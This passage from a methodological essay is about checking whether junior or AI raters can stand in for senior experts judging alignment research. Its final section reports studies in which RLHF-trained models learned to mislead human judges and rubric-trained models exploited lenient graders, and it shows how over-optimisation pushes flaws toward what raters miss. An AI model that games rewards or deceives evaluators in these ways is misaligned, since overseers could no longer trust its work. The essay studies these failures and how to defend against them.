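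Raters don't need equal time, because a model can read a paper in minutes and a person needs longer, but the organiser should record the time allowed. If juniors find 40% of the errors in 20 minutes and 65% in two hours, a comparison using only the 20-minute result would mostly measure the effect of the time limit.

### Building a test for a pool of raters

The planted errors should resemble ones that would make the laboratory's own research untrustworthy. The table gives examples for an invented report on a training method that makes a language model less sycophantic. The original version of the report measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

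| Type of error | Hard to notice | Easy to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | The margin of error treats repeated answers to one question as independent | The percentages in a table add up to 108 |
| Leaked data | Reworded test questions appear in the training examples | The report says that the researchers trained on the test questions |
| Unfair comparison | The researchers tuned the new method for longer than the old one | The old method was used on a weaker model |
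| Omission | The report no longer explains why the researchers excluded 40 questions | The report has no results for the model before training |
| Invalid proxy | The test counts every change of answer, including corrections of wrong answers | The test counts apologies instead of changes of answer |
| Overstated conclusion | The researchers tested only polite objections but claim success for all objections | The report claims that the method makes models honest in general |

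Every error in the table matters, and the columns describe only how easy each one is to notice. Zubeldia and colleagues' severity scale mixes how much an error matters with how easy it is to notice, so a subtle general error could be just a typo, and a junior who overlooks typos may still be an excellent rater.

Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately excluded missing controls and other questions of experimental design, because these often lack a clear right answer. A laboratory has to include them, so it must work harder to check that each planted flaw is fair. The following procedure is a suggestion that draws on several of these studies.

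1. Start with unpublished reports that senior experts consider sound. Some *BMJ* reviewers searched for their test papers and found the original articles. A few then assumed that the research must be good, while others guessed that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder.
2. Plant one serious error in each flawed copy, so that a rater who stops after finding a fatal flaw loses nothing. Edit the rest of the report to fit, but leave enough evidence for a careful reader to notice the problem. Alharbi did this by keeping statements elsewhere in the paper, or a figure, that contradicted the planted error.
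3. Ask two senior experts who did not write the error to check it. *Tampered ML* (2026) shows people an original experiment and a flawed version side by side, asks which is sounder, and only then reveals the flaw so that they can judge whether it is valid. For omissions, another expert should read the flawed copy alone, because the missing sentence is obvious when the original is next to it.
4. Use a clean copy for about half of the readings, and never give a rater two versions of the same report. Tell raters that some reports contain planted errors, but not how many.
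5. Ask for a verdict and up to three serious problems, with the passage and a reason for each. Count a hit only if the rater identifies what is wrong. "The evaluation is weak" should not count as finding an invalid proxy.
6. Have two people score the answers separately. This can work well when the errors are definite, and the *BMJ*'s scorers agreed closely on how many each reviewer had found (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).
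7. Report the results for each type of error and each level of difficulty. An average could hide the fact that nobody found a single omission.

Objections to the clean copies need checking too, because published research usually contains mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 machine-learning papers. GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 per paper, and human experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 reports they examined. Most of the mistakes were minor, but a junior's objection should not count as a false alarm if the mistake is real. GPT-5 found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted, so it probably missed some of the mistakes in the published papers too.

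The test also becomes less informative once raters discuss the errors or a developer trains a model on them, because a high score may then reflect only memory of the answers. Litvak published all 100 errors to demonstrate the method and accepts that they are no longer useful as a benchmark. A laboratory should keep its own errors private and replace some of them each time it runs the test.

### How many errors and raters

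Suppose an organiser wants to know whether assisted juniors find 70% of planted errors when unassisted juniors find 60%. One observation is one rater's success or failure on one error. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353 observations.

This assumes that the observations are independent, which they aren't if one rater supplies several of them, because how careful or tired the rater is tends to affect them all. If the reviewers in the *BMJ* trial had found each of the nine errors independently with a 29% chance, their scores on the first paper would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes the actual standard deviation as 1.9. The variance was therefore about twice what independence would imply, so a similar test would need about twice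 as many observations.

That means roughly 700 observations in each group, or 78 raters who each look for nine errors. If each error is in a separate report, every flawed report is matched with a clean one, and each report takes half an hour to read, the two groups together would spend about 1,400 hours reading. Raters may vary less across separate reports than the *BMJ*'s reviewers did within one paper, so this estimate is probably a little high. An organiser who only wants to detect an improvement from 60% to 80% would need about 18 raters in each group and 320 hours in total.

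Raters also tend to find or miss errors in the same paper together, perhaps because the paper is badly written or on an unfamiliar subject. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error. They planted 177 errors in the astrophysics papers, but the margin for Claude Opus 4.7 with the long prompt was about as wide as 115 independent errors would have given. The margin for GPT-5.5 was no wider than if the errors had been independent, so an organiser can't assume the same correction for every rater.

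Both groups should read the same flawed reports, so that neither scores higher because it got easier errors. But hiring more raters won't make up for having few reports. If 500 people read the same ten reports, the organiser will know very precisely how they do on those ten but much less about how they would do on others.

### Flaws that nobody can plant

Importance is hard to test with planted errors because no single sentence makes a project unimportant the way a wrong number makes a calculation false. An organiser could rewrite a proposal to address a trivial question, but raters might reasonably disagree about whether it was trivial. A false claim of novelty is easier to plant, because the organiser can delete the reference to the closest earlier paper and see whether any rater remembers that paper. This tests whether raters know the literature, but not whether they can judge if a small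 difference from earlier work matters.

A planted-error test can also miss flaws that the people who write it don't recognise. If every senior expert in a laboratory trusts an honesty test that actually measures cautious wording, none of them will plant that flaw, and they may use the same honesty test in their clean copies. A junior who objected to it would then be marked as raising a false alarm. To reduce this risk, the organiser could ask researchers from a rival school of thought to plant some of the errors and to check the objections that the laboratory's own experts reject.

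Even familiar errors may appear in the wrong proportions. Suppose a rater finds 90% of planted calculation errors and 20% of planted omissions. With equal numbers of each, the rater scores 55%. If omissions make up 80% of the serious flaws in real reports, the same rater would find only

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

of them. Nobody knows the true proportions for alignment research. Litvak sampled evenly from different types of error and considers the unknown mixture in real papers the most important limitation of the test.

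Real mistakes avoid this problem but take more work to collect. Xi and colleagues describe earlier datasets of papers withdrawn by their authors, and note that the withdrawal notices often don't specify the error. For one dataset, researchers had to annotate the errors by hand, and found 91 in 83 papers. A laboratory can collect real mistakes more easily by saving the draft of a report whenever somebody finds a serious mistake in it, along with a note of what was wrong and who noticed. Mixing these drafts into the test would show whether raters who are good at finding planted errors also find real ones that the laboratory's own researchers initially missed.

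## Validating substitutes when senior experts disagree

An organiser who plants errors in a paper knows what raters should find, but planted errors can't test judgements of the paper's overall quality or importance. Those judgements are usually checked against the opinions of senior experts. When seniors disagree, there is no single expert answer for a substitute to match. An organiser can instead check whether a substitute agrees with a senior as closely as another senior does, and can compare some ratings with later events, such as replications.

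### How much experts disagree

NeurIPS has twice measured how often reviewing committees disagree by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about half the papers the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which two committees reviewed each of 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Many disagreements were close calls, and overall disagreement falls to 16.0% if decisions that an area chair had marked as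 borderline count as matching. But on 24 papers, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other for rejection.

The two NeurIPS committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. NeurIPS reviewers include students, so these results don't measure disagreement among senior experts alone.

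Grant reviewers also disagree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites studies of the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between proposals. For averaged ratings, it was 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

More expertise does not seem to make reviewers agree more. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small links between agreement and factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones, and more expert pairs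 agreed no more often. Some of the gap between the weaker and the best applications is to be expected, because two reviewers who each approve few applications will seldom approve the same one by chance.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found high agreement among the experts who rated proposals for a European Union fellowship scheme. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

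There is little evidence on expert disagreement in AI safety. The most direct evidence is Baig and colleagues' estimate that two safety researchers shown a pair of proposals would prefer the same one 77% of the time. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate the importance of whole research areas, not individual papers. The standard deviation was about 0.5 points among seven experts rating multi-agent security and about 1.7 points among seven rating feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability. With so few raters per area, chance explains some of this difference, but the results suggest that an organiser should measure senior disagreement separately for each topic.

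### Choosing a measure of agreement

The percentage of matching verdicts is easy to understand but can be misleading. If a senior considers 95% of proposals mediocre, a junior who calls every proposal mediocre without reading any will agree with the senior 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

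Kappa is 0 for the lazy junior and 1 for perfect agreement. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of papers, but their kappa was only about 0.34. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, three AI judges agreed more than 90% of the time on whether research plans were free of ethical problems, but their kappas were below 0.25, mainly because nearly all the plans were fine.

For numerical scores, researchers usually report a correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters with a correlation of r will agree on which of two randomly chosen papers is better with probability

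½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π,

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.40 gives 63%. The 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75, if their pairs were no easier than random ones.

### Comparing a junior with a second senior

Suppose several seniors and juniors score the same papers. Two seniors' scores correlate at 0.40 on average, and a junior's and a senior's at 0.35. The junior then matches a senior nearly as well as another senior does. When choosing the better of two papers, the junior would agree with a senior 61% of the time, and a second senior would agree 63% of the time.

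This comparison is fair because each correlation is between two individuals. An average of several seniors' scores contains less noise than one senior's score, so a junior will correlate more highly with the average. Comparing that higher figure with the 0.40 between two individuals would overstate how well the junior matches a senior.

The organiser may also want to know how well the junior tracks the senior consensus, meaning the average score that a very large number of seniors would give. Write r_SS for the correlation between two seniors and r_JS for the correlation between a junior and a senior. If the seniors' individual deviations from the consensus are random noise,

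junior with consensus = r_JS ÷ √r_SS = 0.35 ÷ √0.40 ≈ 0.55,

one senior with consensus = √r_SS = √0.40 ≈ 0.63.

Averaging several juniors might close the gap. If two juniors' scores correlate at r_JJ, the average of n juniors correlates with the senior consensus at

0.55 × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r_JJ)).

If juniors' ratings correlate with each other at r_JJ = 0.5, the average of two juniors' ratings correlates at 0.64 with a senior's, which matches the result for one senior. If r_JJ = 0.8, two juniors reach only 0.58, and adding more juniors could not raise this above 0.62. In general, a large enough group of juniors can overtake one senior only if r_JJ is below (r_JS ÷ r_SS)², where r_JS is the correlation between a junior and a senior and r_SS is the correlation between two seniors. Here that threshold is 0.77.

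High agreement among juniors is therefore a warning sign. If their scores had only the senior consensus in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.55², or about 0.30. Any correlation above that comes from something the juniors share with each other but not with the seniors. The correlations can't show whether this is a shared error or something the juniors noticed and the seniors missed.

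The organiser would also need thousands of papers to show that a correlation of 0.35 is really lower than one of 0.40. With 100 papers, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.17. If the organiser estimated the two correlations from separate sets of papers, each set would need more than 4,000 papers to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more practical approach is to decide in advance how much worse a substitute is allowed to be, then test whether the shortfall is smaller than that.

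### When noise correction goes wrong

Correcting for noise means dividing by an estimate of the seniors' reliability, and that estimate is often poor. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) used expert ratings of the novelty of 98 research ideas, most of which had only two ratings. When the researchers repeatedly split the ratings of each idea into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.262 on average. Adjusting for the size of the full panel gives

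2 × 0.262 ÷ (1 + 0.262) ≈ 0.415,

with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.605. Suppose a substitute's scores correlated at 0.30 with these experts' average. Dividing by the square root of 0.415 raises that to 0.47, but the interval would allow anything from 0.39 to 0.89. An organiser should report the uncorrected figure too.

Disagreements that are not random pose a more basic problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three mental health experts rate AI responses. Only about 27% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected differences between the responses. The experts disagreed systematically because they held different views of what an AI system should do. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. Averaging such ratings may produce a position that none of the experts holds. If alignment researchers disagree because they belong to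 different schools of thought, an organiser should calculate a junior rater's agreement with each school separately.

Discussion can also make noise look smaller than it is. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score at NeurIPS 2014 into the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and an opinion particular to that reviewer. After removing harshness, they found that shared quality (a variance of 1.28) and individual opinion (1.27) contributed about equally. If so, the average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers should have correlated at

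1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.75.

The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with the model's figure for single reviewers (0.50), not for averages. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would make their opinions look more widely shared than they were. That could explain the gap between the actual correlation and the model's figure for averages, and it is another reason to collect senior experts' scores before they talk to each other.

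### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a second senior into a test that a substitute passes or fails. They designed it for AI models that replace human annotators (people who label data), but an organiser could use it for a junior in the same way. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. With three seniors and a junior who all score the same 100 papers, it works as follows:

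1. Set one senior aside.
2. For each paper, measure how far the junior's score is from those of the other two seniors. Do the same for the senior who was set aside.
3. Calculate the share of papers on which the junior is at least as close as that senior, and the share on which the senior is at least as close as the junior. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the junior's share is greater than the senior's share minus a margin, ε.
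5. Repeat this for each of the other seniors, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Pass the junior if the result is significant for at least half of the seniors.

Suppose the junior is at least as close on 64 papers and the senior on 66, including 30 ties. The senior's lead is 0.02, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.84. With a margin of 0.2, the test statistic is

(0.02 − 0.2) ÷ (0.84 ÷ √100) ≈ −2.1,

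which is significant even after the correction if the results for the other two seniors are similar. The junior passes. With a margin of 0.1, the same junior fails, and would need about 400 papers to pass.

Whether a substitute passes therefore depends heavily on the margin. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with ten datasets, almost every AI model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 when the humans are experts, because experts are expensive and a cheaper replacement can be worthwhile even if it is slightly worse. Juniors save less money than an AI model does, so a smaller margin would suit them better. The organiser should choose the margin before seeing any scores.

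The test assumes that the remaining seniors' combined opinions are a fair approximation of the right answer, and that every senior's view counts equally. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal rater under their test always gives the humans' average score, or the majority's label when the ratings are categories. A junior can therefore do well on the test by predicting what seniors will say, even when the seniors are wrong.

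The test can also pass a useless rater when most items deserve the same score. In one set of ratings of how faithful summaries were to their sources, 89% of the scores were 5 out of 5. A rater who always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the humans on at least 89% of items. Giving more weight to items with rare scores corrects for this. Research ratings need this correction if most papers are mediocre and only a few are excellent.

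A laboratory with only one suitable senior can use another version of the test, which checks whether an AI model matches that senior more closely than non-experts do. This could help the laboratory choose between an AI rater and a group of juniors. But very weak juniors would make the AI rater look good by comparison, so the laboratory should also report how well the juniors agree with each other.

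### A test for papers with different reviewers

Calderon and colleagues' test needs the same people to rate many of the same papers, which rarely happens in peer review. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the candidate substitute's rating, and measures agreement within the original and mixed panels. It repeats this many times with random samples of the items. The candidate passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. If the seniors' agreement is 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the mixed panel's agreement may fall by 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06, to 0.34.

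Omar and colleagues checked the test with simulated raters whose true accuracy they controlled. With 100 items, it passed 88% of candidates that were better than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. They also tried it on images with known labels, where it passed eight of the nine combinations of AI model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

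The test becomes unreliable when the humans hardly agree. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs include the candidate, so a candidate who answers at random lowers agreement by about two thirds. If the humans' agreement is only 0.05, it falls by about 0.03, well within the permitted drop of 0.095. In the simulations, random raters began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Experts' ratings of research can easily be that inconsistent. A laboratory whose seniors barely agree should clarify or divide the question before looking for substitutes.

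Another simulation used a larger and a smaller group of raters with different standards. A candidate who followed the smaller group rarely passed if the larger group dominated the pool. In a field with rival schools, a junior trained by a minority school could therefore fail for that reason alone. Running the test within each school would reveal this, but it requires at least three ratings per paper from each school.

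### Model and human ratings at the Unjournal

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and other social sciences, and publishes their ratings. In *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026), the AI model GPT-5 Pro rated 45 of these papers using the same guidelines as the experts. Each rating was a percentile from 0 to 100.

| Overall rating | Two human evaluators | GPT-5 Pro and the human average |
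|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Rank correlation, adjusted to a single human | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Average difference, in percentile points | 11.0 | 10.3 |

GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, as measured by the adjusted rank correlation. But the 95% interval for pairs of experts runs from 0.13 to 0.66, so the model's agreement could be noticeably higher or lower than a second expert's. A figure in the same paper gives the correlation between experts as 0.38 instead of 0.43.

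The model does much worse on the ordinary correlation. Klotzbücher and colleagues found that GPT-5 Pro pulled its scores towards the middle when the experts rated a paper very highly or very harshly. A rank correlation doesn't show this compression because it uses only the order of the scores. The average difference doesn't reveal it either, because scores near the middle are seldom far from anyone else's. The model's scores were least informative for the papers that would matter to a laboratory that wants to fund a few outstanding projects.

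The study also shows that a substitute can agree with an expert more than two experts agree with each other. Human evaluators' ratings of how far a paper advances knowledge correlated at only 0.18 with each other, while GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated at 0.46 with the human average, or about 0.36 after adjustment to a single human. This is possible because a rater who tracks the consensus with little noise can predict one expert's ratings better than another noisy expert does. In the earlier example, a rater who knew the senior consensus perfectly would correlate at 0.63 with a single senior, compared with 0.40 for a second senior.

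### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent, but not correct, if both chose papers by counting the references. A substitute can likewise match seniors by copying a superficial habit of theirs. Suppose a junior and a senior correlate at 0.35, and the scores of each correlate at 0.5 with how polished the writing is. Among equally polished papers, their correlation is only

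(0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.13.

Polished writing may be a sign of careful work, so this calculation doesn't prove that the junior's judgement is shallow. A better check is to rewrite some papers in plainer or more elegant prose and see which raters' scores change.

Raters can also give matching scores for different reasons. In Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, one AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made, while a second human raised 25.8%. When the comparison with a second expert is applied to reasons instead of scores, the AI reviewer passes, but two humans overlap so little that the standard is low. Organisers should check both scores and reasons, because a junior who gives a paper the right score for a mistaken reason is likely to misjudge the next one.

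No agreement test can detect an error that both the senior experts and the substitute make. Omar and colleagues describe this as a limitation of every test that relies on human ratings.

An average can also hide failure on rare, important papers. Suppose 5 of 100 papers are outstanding, and a junior matches the senior consensus on all the others but calls these five ordinary. The junior agrees with the seniors 95% of the time but finds none of the outstanding papers. The organiser should report results for the top papers separately, but the NeurIPS committees' choices suggest that one panel's list of top papers is unreliable. A paper should go on the list only if several seniors independently choose it, and they may have to read hundreds of papers to find twenty that qualify.

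### Checking ratings against later events

Comparing ratings with later outcomes avoids some of these problems. Citations are the easiest outcome to collect. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 rejected papers, and among these, papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying strong ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this range restriction makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement with reviewers about the best papers as proof of foresight.

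Retractions and refutations are closer to a test of correctness, but retractions are rare. If one paper in 1,000 is retracted, a laboratory would need ratings of 20,000 papers to include 20 retracted ones. Some retractions follow fraud that no reader could have detected, and many wrong papers are never retracted. A laboratory could instead use alignment papers that later work has refuted, but raters may have heard about the refutation, and an AI system's training data may mention it.

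Replication is more informative because researchers can choose which findings to repeat and collect forecasts before repeating them. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Accuracy was 59% among those who read only a plain description of each study and 67% among those who also learned the strength of the original statistical evidence.

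*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The researchers traded in prediction markets, where a contract's price reflects the group's estimate of the probability that a finding will replicate. Market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the findings. The researchers' average survey answers correlated with the outcomes almost as well as the market prices did (0.56 and 0.58).

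The gap between 67% and 73% doesn't measure what expertise adds, because the two studies used different sets of findings and the 73% comes from pooled judgements, while the 67% is for individuals. Together, the studies suggest that non-experts can do part of this job, especially when given the right statistic. But many of the findings in the first study were about everyday behaviour, which most people know something about, while laypeople have no such experience of language models' internal activity.

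Forecasting new results is a harder test, even for experts. In a 2024 study by Luo and colleagues, cited by Calderon and colleagues, human experts predicted the results of neuroscience experiments with 63.4% accuracy and AI models with 81.4%. In AI research, a majority vote of specialists did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two ideas. If seniors forecast this poorly, a junior's disagreement with them is weak evidence against the junior.

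A laboratory can produce its own outcomes by rerunning alignment experiments, which often takes days instead of the months or years that a psychology replication needs. Before each rerun, juniors, seniors and an AI system would separately state the probability that the main result will hold. The organiser can score each forecast with the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the result holds and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the result holds and 0.64 if it fails. If 80% of the laboratory's results hold up, somebody who always says 80% will average 0.16 without reading anything, so a rater has to beat that figure to show any skill.

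This test can detect when juniors outperform seniors, which an agreement test can't. It could also show which of two disagreeing seniors is more accurate. But a rerun can't show whether a proxy is valid or a result is important. The laboratory still depends on seniors' opinions for those judgements, though some will become testable as new models arrive. It should keep every dated rating from juniors and seniors, including ratings of work it rejected, so that it can score them when they become testable.

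## Training AI systems on substitute ratings

A laboratory that has tested its junior raters knows how well they judge its current research. If it then uses their ratings to train the AI system that writes the research, the research will shift toward whatever the raters reward. Raters who judged the earlier research accurately can become unreliable on the new research, even if their skill has not declined.

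### Why a reward needs a better rater than a journal does

A hypothetical AI system writes reports of experiments. Out of every 100 reports, 59 are sound, 40 contain a bug that the junior rater always catches, and one lacks a control experiment, an omission the rater never notices. The rater catches 40 of the 41 flawed reports, a sensitivity of 98%. This rater would serve a journal well, because 59 of the 60 reports that pass are sound.

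The rater's scores now serve as the training reward. Reports with a bug score badly, so each round of training halves their number relative to sound reports. Reports without a control score best, because their results look cleaner, so each round doubles their number relative to sound reports.

| Rounds of training | Reports that the rater passes | Reports that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 59% |
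| 1 | 75% | 73% |
| 3 | 93% | 82% |
| 4 | 97% | 76% |
| 6 | 99% | 48% |

Ratings and true quality rise together for three rounds. Ratings then keep rising while quality falls, which is over-optimisation. By the sixth round, nearly all the remaining flaws are missing controls, which the rater almost never catches, so its sensitivity is about 1% even though it still catches every bug.

Real training is less tidy than this, but the mechanism is the one Bowkis and colleagues warn about, in which optimisation pressure concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Human authors also learn to please reviewers, but they write a few papers a year for reviewers who keep changing. An AI system in training may get tens of thousands of scores from the same source.

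Human juniors could hardly supply 100,000 ratings, which would take 10,000 hours at six minutes each. Developers therefore usually train an AI grader to imitate human ratings and use its scores as the reward. The system being trained can then exploit the mistakes the grader learned from the juniors as well as the grader's own.

### An experiment on human approval and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people easier to fool. Some models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. Other models wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

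| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, grader trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, grader trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

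The share of correct answers barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not making less effort. But those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote.

Later work weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, so the model could not learn to answer correctly. The grader never saw the stories, so it could only reward answers that sounded right.

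Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general grader, this time using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the over-optimisation disappeared. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on other details. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates how much misleading it causes.

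The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of results in a well-run laboratory, but they show what happens when a grader lacks the information needed to answer the question. A junior who scores reports without seeing the code or data is in much the same position.

### Over-optimisation against a rubric

More recent experiments gave the grader the whole answer and a detailed rubric, and over-optimisation still occurred. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions.

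Before training, the grader GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then examined the criteria that it newly marked as satisfied during training. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% later. With a better grader, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The gap between the graders was thus much larger during training than the nine percentage points measured in an ordinary agreement test.

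Both graders mistakenly gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted remarks on the right topic in place of the required claim. A junior rater working through a checklist in a hurry could easily make the same mistakes.

The rubric had a weakness that better grading could not fix. After a model was trained on medical questions with the better grader, the panel preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to including something, and very little to penalising mistakes or padding. The alignment checklist sketched earlier would have the same problem if used as a reward, because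 a paper can satisfy every item by stating something.

### Fresh expert feedback for a weak grader

Ye and Benton tested a remedy in the experiment described earlier, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 plans alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for the senior expert. Each plan must fit into about a week of work, and a score of 50 out of 100 means a plan that a median alignment researcher might write.

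Training directly on Opus's scores gained 18 points. Training with Haiku as the grader recovered at most 39% of that gap, or about seven points. Even that result needed some expert help, because Ye and Benton had Opus check the plans every 50 to 100 training steps and went back to the previous version of the model when Opus's scores began to fall.

Better instructions for the weak grader did not help. Rubrics based on Opus's comments recovered about 35%, and showing the grader examples of Opus's grading was largely ineffective. Fine-tuning, which changes the grader itself, worked much better:

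1. Opus writes a report and a score for each of several thousand plans from the untrained model (3,000 in the cheaper version and 6,000 in the other).
2. The grader trains to reproduce these reports and scores.
3. The model that writes the plans trains against the grader for 250 steps.
4. Opus judges 1,500 or 3,000 new plans from the current model, the grader trains on those too, and the cycle continues.

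Both versions recovered the whole gap, with about a tenth as many expert judgements as direct training.

Ye and Benton also ran a parallel experiment on short stories, which suggests why the method works. A grader that had seen only the untrained model's stories could not recover the whole gap, while graders from later cycles could. As the model changes, it starts to produce work unlike anything in the grader's first examples. A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores began to fail within 200 steps of every update, whereas one that learned only from the expert's written comments worked about as well as one that learned from both. A laboratory should therefore ask its senior experts to write down their reasons, even if it only needs a score.

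No human rated anything in these experiments. "Full recovery" means that Opus rated the plans as highly as those from direct training, so any error in Opus's ratings counts as quality. Haiku may also imitate another model from the same company more easily than it would a human senior. Using Opus as the only judge leaves out the disagreement common among human seniors. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results could differ noticeably between identical runs.

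Even with this saving, human experts would have a lot of work to do. Direct training took on the order of 100,000 judgements, so a tenth of that is around 10,000. At six minutes each, those would take 1,000 hours of senior time, and detailed written reports would take much longer. The experiment supports continuing to update a weak grader, but it does not suggest that a few dozen senior ratings would be enough to train one.

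### Audits and escalation

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studied how to divide a fine-tuning budget between good labels and weak labels that cost a tenth as much. It was best to buy only weak labels on a small budget, many weak labels and some good ones on a medium budget, and only good labels on a large budget. The weak labels came from a small AI model, so the exact thresholds don't carry over to junior raters, but a mixture is a sensible starting point for a laboratory that can afford some senior time.

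Juniors can rate everything and pass the doubtful cases to seniors. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses AI models in the junior role. It sends the items with the most uncertain labels to experts and sets the cut-off so that the overall error stays within a chosen limit. In labelling articles for media bias, two AI models used separately saved about 14% and 8% of the expert labels, while choosing between them for each article saved about 42%. Matching each report to a junior who knows its subject might bring a similar benefit.

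Sending only disagreements to a senior can't catch errors that both juniors make. Suppose two juniors judge the same 1,000 reports and disagree on 150, which go to a senior. If they agree on the wrong verdict for 40 of the other 850, nobody will look at those 40 again. If a senior also audits 60 of the 850, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 40 is about 95%.

Disputed items may not be the best ones for teaching a grader either. In their story experiment, Ye and Benton collected expert feedback on the items where the weak grader's scores varied most, or where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method did better than choosing items at random. Escalation is useful for getting individual verdicts right, but a laboratory should set aside part of its senior experts' time for random audits before escalating anything.

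Audits work only if the juniors can't tell which reports a senior will read. The seniors should not see the juniors' scores, because those scores could bias their own, just as knowing about an earlier rejection could bias the student reviewers at ICML 2020.

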